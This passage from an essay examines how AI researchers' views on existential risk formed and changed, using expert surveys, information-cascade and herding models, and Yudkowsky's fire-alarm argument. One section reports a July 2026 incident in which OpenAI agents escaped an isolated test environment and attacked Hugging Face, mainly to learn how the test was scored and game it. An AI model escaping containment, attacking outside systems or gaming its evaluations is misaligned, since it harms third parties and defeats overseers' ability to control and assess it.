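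The campaign group Palisade Research then published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, a figure he found absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews don't show what the typical employee thinks, though they do show that people inside these companies could now discuss the risk on camera under their own names.

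Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Irving said companies exaggerate how much they depend on an agreement with one another, and that any of them could simply stop. The call for slower development would be surprising if the companies' warnings were pure marketing, but if the warnings are taken literally, one would expect more than a request.

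### What the wider field answers

AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey three times. A group led by Baobao Zhang also ran a follow-up in 2019, in which the median answer to a similar question about extremely bad outcomes was 2%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

AI Impacts collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the main results and compares them with earlier rounds.

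| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two different questions. Respondents to the 2016 question had to assume that HLMI will arrive, but the later question has no such condition, so a respondent who thinks HLMI will never arrive can answer zero. Besides extinction, the later question covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

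Forecasts moved most after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the expected date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier in a single year (from 2060, by its own calculation). The odd gap between the dates for HLMI and for the automation of all jobs remained. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every occupation by 2116, and those in 2024 said 2098, still 56 years after their date for HLMI.

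Concern about existential risk did not follow the same path. Between 2016 and 2023 Hinton and Bengio voiced their concerns publicly and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, but the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. It then doubled to 10%, though a small shift in opinion can cause such a jump when people prefer round numbers and many are choosing between 5 and 10. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives it as 16.2% in 2023, and Portfolio gives it as 18.3% in 2024. In both years at least half the respondents were far less worried than Hubinger's colleagues sound, while a minority was very worried. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree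 on anything.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that 68% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Opinion on what to do has moved further than opinion on the danger. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 72% by 2024. But respondents split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster than it was (34%), at the same speed (29%) or more slowly (34%).

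These samples differ somewhat. The 2016 survey covered two conferences and got replies from 21% of the people it contacted. The latest one covered six conferences and journals and got replies from about 10%. AI Impacts thinks this survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to reply.

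The published figures have now become something like conventional wisdom. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the models agreed with one another far more closely than human experts do. Their agreement is not evidence about the danger because, according to the paper, they are probably repeating their training data, which includes reports of the surveys.

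### A possible danger among many

Researchers who think extinction is possible usually worry more about other things. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. That is consistent with a median of 10%, since people can think a disaster is possible without it being their main concern.

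*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for their three biggest concerns for 2025 to 2030. Their answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, just ahead of the centralisation of power. The period is too short to cover most of what Nick Bostrom worried about.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 38% chose malicious use by people. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 16% wanted a temporary pause. The sample is small and the researchers responded during intense media coverage, so the drop since 2024 in support for going faster may reflect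 the timing of the poll as much as any lasting change in opinion.

Twenty of the twenty-five researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. In 2016, half the respondents to the AI Impacts survey had thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be right. The interviewees were a small, selected group and disagreed about what would happen once machines could do the research, but the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965 had become a practical worry for people who build these systems.

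### How the old claims have fared

Of the arguments for dismissing the risk, the claim that advanced AI was far off has held up worst. Edward Feigenbaum said in 2015 that AI was "eons away", and Ng spoke of hundreds of years. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times noted, AI systems had helped to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. People were also arguing about whether AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of respondents in the Cybernews poll said it did, another 24% expected it within two years, and only 4% thought it could never be built.

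The sceptics still have an argument, since just over half of the same researchers thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is close to what Ng and LeCun said in 2015. Nobody has shown that they were wrong about that, and a skilled machine mathematician may still lack things that LeCun considers essential. But anyone who was calm because AGI seemed far away has lost most of that reason. LeCun's comparison with a journey through foggy mountains has aged better than Ng's with Mars, because LeCun did not claim to know how far there was to go. Nicholas Carlini later admitted that he had treated GPT-2's weakness as a reason not to worry about its successors. Many of his colleagues had reasoned the same way.

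The claim that working on the problem so early was useless has a mixed record. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Shane Legg, published a method for training a system from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, so that nobody has to write down the objective. They tested it on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions, and it became a standard step in making chatbots. This early safety work carried over to systems nobody had foreseen. The method also made those systems easier to sell, which some people who fear AI count against it.

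Ng's side can point to MIRI's early theory, much of which concerned idealised reasoners that have little in common with a language model. Engineers have found few uses for it. Researchers who said in 2015 that nobody knew what an AGI would look like were right about that part of the field. Most of the work that lasted could be tested on the machines of the time, as Legg had suggested at NIPS.

The claim that very capable AI would be dangerous is the hardest of the old ones to judge, because no one has built a machine much smarter than people in every field. The most relevant incident so far took place in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that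 about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it.

This is evidence against two claims LeCun made in 2019. He argued that trained systems only carried out their task and could not look for new ways to pursue an objective, but these agents found one that their makers had not intended. He also thought that harmful behaviour of this kind would need a built-in drive to dominate, which nobody gave the agents. They were pursuing a score, which is much closer to Russell's account of a machine that causes harm while pursuing a goal somebody set for it.

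LeCun's larger point was that people would make mistakes, survive them and correct them, and so far the incident supports that. Nobody died, and people could find out afterwards what the agents had done and why.

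## Testing the explanations: copying, caution or judgement

How the sceptics came to agree affects how strong their agreement was as evidence. It doesn't settle whether they were right, because a group can be right or wrong whether its members copied one another or thought hard on their own.

### Copying, with numbers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can settle on one opinion on the basis of very little evidence. In its simplest model, people choose between two options one after another. Each has a private signal and sees what earlier people chose, but not why. Suppose AI researchers say in turn whether the risk is serious, both answers are equally likely to be correct at the start, and each researcher's private signal is right with probability 0.6. Researchers whose evidence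 is evenly balanced toss a coin.

The first researcher relies only on her own signal. Suppose it points against the risk, so she dismisses the risk. If the second researcher's signal points the same way, he agrees with her. If it points to danger, it exactly cancels what he has learned from her, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the second researcher has dismissed the risk too, and the third researcher's own signal points to danger. She knows that the first signal was against the risk and that the second probably was, though he may have decided by a coin flip. If the risk isn't serious, the probability of two dismissals is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48. If it is serious, the probability is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28. Her own signal has probability 0.4 if the risk isn't serious and 0.6 if it is. Multiplying gives 0.192 for "not serious" and 0.168 for "serious", so dismissal has a 53% chance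 of being right, and she dismisses the risk. If her signal had agreed with the other two, the chance would have been 72%, and she would also have dismissed it.

The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third and faces the same choice she did. So does everyone after him, which means a thousand dismissals provide no more evidence than the first two.

To find out how often this goes wrong, suppose that the risk really is serious and let *p* be the probability that a signal is right. The first two researchers both dismiss the risk if her signal is wrong and his is either wrong too, or right but the coin goes against it. This has probability (1−*p*)[(1−*p*) + *p*/2], or (1−*p*)(2−*p*)/2, which is 0.28 when *p* is 0.6. They contradict each other with probability *p*(1−*p*), or 0.24. In that case their statements cancel, and the third researcher starts again as if nobody had spoken.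 The chance that a wrong cascade eventually takes hold is thus 0.28 divided by 1 − 0.24:

(1−*p*)(2−*p*) / [2(1−*p*+*p*²)] ≈ 0.37

The profession ends up right 63% of the time, only slightly more often than a researcher who consults nobody. If 101 researchers wrote down their private signals and counted them, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Even if each signal is right 75% of the time, the consensus is right only 81% of the time.

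A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the outcome worse. If her signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second researcher defers to her and so does everyone after him. The consensus then rests on one person's evidence and is right 61% of the time, compared with 63% if her signal were no better than the others'. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the juniors could not defer. Journalists in 2015 did roughly the opposite by seeking the views of two senior researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng.

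Unlike the people in the model, real researchers speak in no fixed order and can explain their reasoning. In the model, people who can see one another's signals eventually reach the right answer. Cascades also tend not to form when people can choose from a continuous range, because even a small private doubt shifts what they say. A researcher who told a reporter "about 4%" would have given colleagues more to learn from than one who said he wasn't worried. Most newspaper readers got only the second kind of answer, which is close to the model's two-way choice.

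Copying is also a normal part of science. Very few people have examined the evidence that the Earth is round, and even physicists can't check every major theory. Bikhchandani and his co-authors therefore expected a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters.

### Caution, and how to tell it from copying

People may also go along with others to protect their standing. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that a manager who cares about his reputation in the labour market can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore his own information. In their model, even the managers don't know which of them are good judges. Good judges tend to receive the same signal, so a manager who contradicts a colleague makes both look more likely to be poor judges.

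Scharfstein and Stein thought their result required good judges to make correlated mistakes. In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the result requires this only in a special case. They also showed that people who copy to be right and people who copy to look good can make identical choices. A historian who knew only who had dismissed AI risk, and in what order, might therefore be unable to tell the two motives apart.

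In this model, the market eventually learns whether an investment paid off. A researcher's colleagues in 2015 weren't going to learn for decades whether AI was dangerous, so they could judge him only by how sensible he sounded at the time. That would make repeating the common view even safer.

The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, his term for misstating what one wants or believes under social pressure. He used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who hate a government may keep quiet for years, but once they believe it will fall, they become more willing to oppose it openly. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasts this kind of conformity with a cascade. People in a cascade are close to undecided, so a small surprise can change what they do, whereas conformity that rests on punishment is much harder to disturb.

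Copying, caution and independent judgement should therefore leave different traces:

| | Information cascade | Reputational herding | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous against public answers | They match | Anonymous answers show more concern | They match |
| Guesses about colleagues' views | Roughly right about what colleagues think, but too generous about how much they have examined | Too few colleagues thought to be worried | No consistent error |
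| What reverses the consensus | A little new public evidence | A sign that dissent has become safe | Evidence strong enough to change people's own assessments |
| Reasons of their own | Few, since most people rely on what others concluded | Private reasons for concern that people don't voice | Many, and tied to each person's own work |

Even in a cascade, researchers' anonymous and public answers match only if they are asked the same yes-or-no question both times. The third researcher in the example dismisses the risk in public. If a questionnaire asks her for the probability that the risk is serious, she will answer 47% if her own signal pointed toward it and 28% if it pointed against it. A survey that asks for probabilities can therefore find widespread doubt behind a uniform public opinion, even if nobody has hidden their views.

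### What the evidence fits

On timing, the anonymous complaints in the 2016 survey matched what LeCun and Ng had told reporters. On danger, anonymous and public views seem to differ, since the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance while famous sceptics joked about Mars. But the jokes and the percentages mostly came from different people, and nobody has compared a researcher's survey answers with that researcher's public statements. A cascade could also produce such a gap when a questionnaire asks for percentages.

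Most respondents favoured other work in AI over work on this problem. If many had been hiding serious alarm, they would probably have used their anonymity to ask for more work on it. The best evidence that researchers hid their concern is still testimony about unnamed colleagues, from Stuart Russell in 2015 and Jacob Coxon in 2026.

Researchers' guesses about one another's views also give little support to the idea that they shared a hidden fear. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 guessed their colleagues' opinion of catastrophe almost exactly, but the open mockery that David Krueger remembers had long faded by then, and a survey in 2014 might have found something different. The closest early evidence comes from a 2016 survey, in which most respondents wrongly thought they agreed with the typical researcher about AI timelines. They overlooked disagreement on both sides, whereas pluralistic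 ignorance about the danger would require them to overlook mainly the people who were worried.

### Why the consensus lasted, and what moved it

A cascade ought to be easy to break. In the worked example, a researcher who has heard only the dismissals is 63% confident that the risk isn't serious. A public report of danger that is only as reliable as one person's private signal lowers her confidence to 53%. If her own signal also points to danger, she will now say so, and the researchers after her can start learning again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated reports when signals are right three times in four. Without reports, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

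The field received several such reports in 2014 and 2015. Nick Bostrom published his book, Russell supported the argument, and the founders of DeepMind signed an open letter. If the consensus had been a pure cascade, Russell's support alone might have been enough to make people rely on their own judgement again. Krueger's colleagues instead decided that Russell was the wrong kind of AI researcher. A cascade can survive new evidence if people give it almost no weight, but then they are deciding whom to ignore as well as inferring things from what others say.

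Researchers' response to ChatGPT looks more like independent judgement, at least on timing. Within a year, their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence became much earlier, as might happen when a machine does something people had thought was far off. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome didn't change, which is also reasonable if they thought a good chatbot was evidence of how soon AI would arrive but not of whether people could control it.

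Public statements changed faster than the median did. Hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement in May 2023, within a month of the news that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. This resembles one of Kuran's revolutions, in which people speak up because others have. But GPT-4 had come out in March, so many of the signatories got new evidence about the technology at almost the same time as they saw others speak up.

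Even for simpler decisions than whether to take AI risk seriously, it can be hard to work out why people changed their minds. Farmers in Iowa began planting hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941, and those in one study had known about it for an average of nine years before they tried it. Bikhchandani and his co-authors suggest that farmers copied one another's refusal until better information broke the cascade. But farmers who each waited sensibly for results would have behaved in much the same way.

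### The case for independent judgement

The leading sceptics had their own reasons. Ng argued from machine translation, LeCun from animal behaviour, and Rodney Brooks from the trouble with imagined technologies that have no stated limits. Some of these arguments are weak, but they are so different that the sceptics are unlikely to have been only repeating one another.

Their opinion of timing is also easy to explain without social pressure. A researcher in 2015 who knew about the field's failed forecasts, and saw every day how little his own systems could do, had enough reason to conclude on his own that the problem could wait.

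Many scientists also distrust long arguments about things that don't exist yet. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objected that every doomsday scenario involves "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail. If an argument has six steps and each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 12% likely. That is a good reason not to be certain of doom, but a 12% chance of extinction would still be alarming. Yampolskiy also argues that dangerous AI could arise in countless ways, including by deliberate design, so ruling out one scenario doesn't rule out the rest.

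But most researchers had the same failed forecasts and weak systems in mind, which makes their agreement less informative. If each piece of evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time, ten people who reach the same conclusion from separate pieces justify about 98% confidence in it. If all ten drew it from the same textbook chapter, they justify only 60%, the same as one careful reader would, even if each of them reasoned independently.

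The case for independent judgement is weaker among less prominent researchers. A third of the respondents to the 2016 survey had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and Krueger had the impression that most of his colleagues had never thought about what would happen afterwards. If a few leaders had reasons for their views and many followers had none, the result would look like a cascade started by a well-known first speaker. But a researcher who had not studied the danger might still have had sound reasons to think it remote.

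Stigma and career interest could also have reduced the concern researchers expressed in public, even if many of them had thought about the subject. A student might hide his worry from a supervisor, and a professor might not want his life's work to be dangerous.

### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument that people were holding back for fear of embarrassment. The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when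 the smoke made them cough.

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one of them would report it more than 98% of the time, but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups.

Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people trying to appear calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without losing face. He thinks people who hesitate in such situations believe they are unsure about the fire when they are really worried about looking foolish.

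He argued that AI researchers who said it was too early to act were waiting for an alarm that would never sound. He expected the signs of approaching AGI to remain open to dispute. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait will, in the best case, act too late to help much. He also proposed a check on people's sincerity. If they really believed that nothing useful could be done yet, they should be troubled by this and have a plan for when to begin. He said that anyone who knew of no useful research should spend two hours trying to think of some.

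A calm researcher without such a plan may well have been procrastinating. But most people have no plan for threats they consider remote, including some they are right to ignore. Yudkowsky borrows Russell's comparison with an alien fleet due in thirty years, and one reader replied that nobody builds an alarm for an alien invasion before seeing a spaceship. The students could all see the smoke, but researchers in 2015 disagreed about whether there was any sign of danger.

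The experiment doesn't clearly support embarrassment over copying as the explanation. Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts surveys, points out that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation, that people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. Students who stayed put tended to say it probably wasn't smoke. If they meant it, they had learned something false from the others in the room, as people do in a wrong cascade. Bikhchandani and his co-authors raise the same possibility about Solomon Asch's famous experiments, in which people gave wrong answers about the length of lines after hearing others give them. Asch's subjects may have been afraid to stand out, or they may have thought so many people were unlikely to be mistaken.

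Grace tentatively accepts that fear of looking scared makes people less cautious, but she doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks social fear slows people down without stopping them, and that they more often escape danger because evidence builds up, people discuss the danger more, and a few brave individuals put up with the embarrassment and make it easier for everyone else.

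Grace's account fits the years after 2017 better than Yudkowsky's does. Support for safety research among surveyed researchers grew considerably between 2016 and 2024, although no single event made the danger undeniable. But Grace doesn't claim that this process is fast enough, and Yudkowsky mainly feared that people would be late.

Some sceptics expected better warning. Oren Etzioni later argued that certain advances, which he called canaries in the coal mine, would signal AGI well before it arrived. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post discusses his argument, replies that such signals help only if they leave ample time before AGI. A researcher could honestly believe they would, in which case waiting would reflect a judgement about how AI develops rather than timidity.

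Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who thought AI was further away than he did, gave a more ordinary reason for her choice of work. She believed useful safety research was already possible, but she worked on applications, mainly because that was the job she could do. Some of the researchers who called Russell's problem important in 2016 but preferred other work may have had the same reason.

### Yampolskiy's list of causes

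Yampolskiy offers several explanations for scepticism. Some critics don't know the literature. Others have met only weak versions of the arguments, or treat a flaw in one route to disaster as a refutation of every such route. He adds optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less at risk than other people, and confirmation bias, which leads people to read new information as support for what they already believe. He also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that the prospect of a machine outperforming people may threaten their self-worth, and that people who feel more secure may be more willing to listen.

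Ignorance of the literature is the most useful item on the list, because readers can check it. A critic who says that machines won't develop human ambitions has not answered Russell, whatever the critic's motives. The psychological causes are harder to use. A biased person can still be correct, and no reply from a sceptic could show that his self-worth had not influenced his opinion.

Yampolskiy compares the AI industry to tobacco companies that told the public cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate despite knowing better. The conflict of interest is similar, but researchers could count cancer deaths among smokers, and there was no comparable evidence of harm from superintelligence in 2015 because it didn't exist. Yampolskiy partly concedes this by reserving the word "denial" mainly for people who reject the risks of existing systems. He calls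 doubt about future ones "skepticism", since nobody can yet test a superintelligence.

He also appeals to a consensus of his own. He defines sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures as proof of broad agreement. Most people who join that community do so because they are already worried, so their agreement is to be expected. He cannot consistently count these signatures as evidence while listing "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the biased objections, unless he shows that the safety researchers reached their opinion more independently.

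### Alarm can spread in the same way

The cascade model works the same way whichever answer comes first. If the risk is not serious but the first two speakers say it is, everyone after them will raise the alarm too. When the risk is not serious and signals are right 60% of the time, the profession will end up wrongly alarmed 37% of the time. Early medical reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol set off a craze for oat bran products. A later study contradicted the reports and ended the craze, and another then found that oat bran was moderately effective.

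A newcomer to LessWrong in 2012 met confident, articulate people who had already decided that AI was dangerous. Deferring to them was as reasonable as a doctoral student in Montreal deferring to Yoshua Bengio. Concern for reputation can also discourage people from doubting the risk. An employee of an organisation that exists to prevent extinction has a career at stake and friends to disappoint if they come to think extinction is very unlikely. When Hinton spoke out in 2023, many people who could not assess his reasons had good grounds to trust him, which made him as influential a first speaker as LeCun had been for the other side.

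The tests in the table are no easier to apply to people who are alarmed about AI than to those who dismissed the risk. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, several employees of AI companies publicly gave their own estimates of the risk. They may have felt safer because a colleague had already spoken, or copied his view, or reacted separately to events such as the attack on Hugging Face in July. Their percentages reveal more private information than a yes or no would, provided each person settled on a figure before hearing the others.
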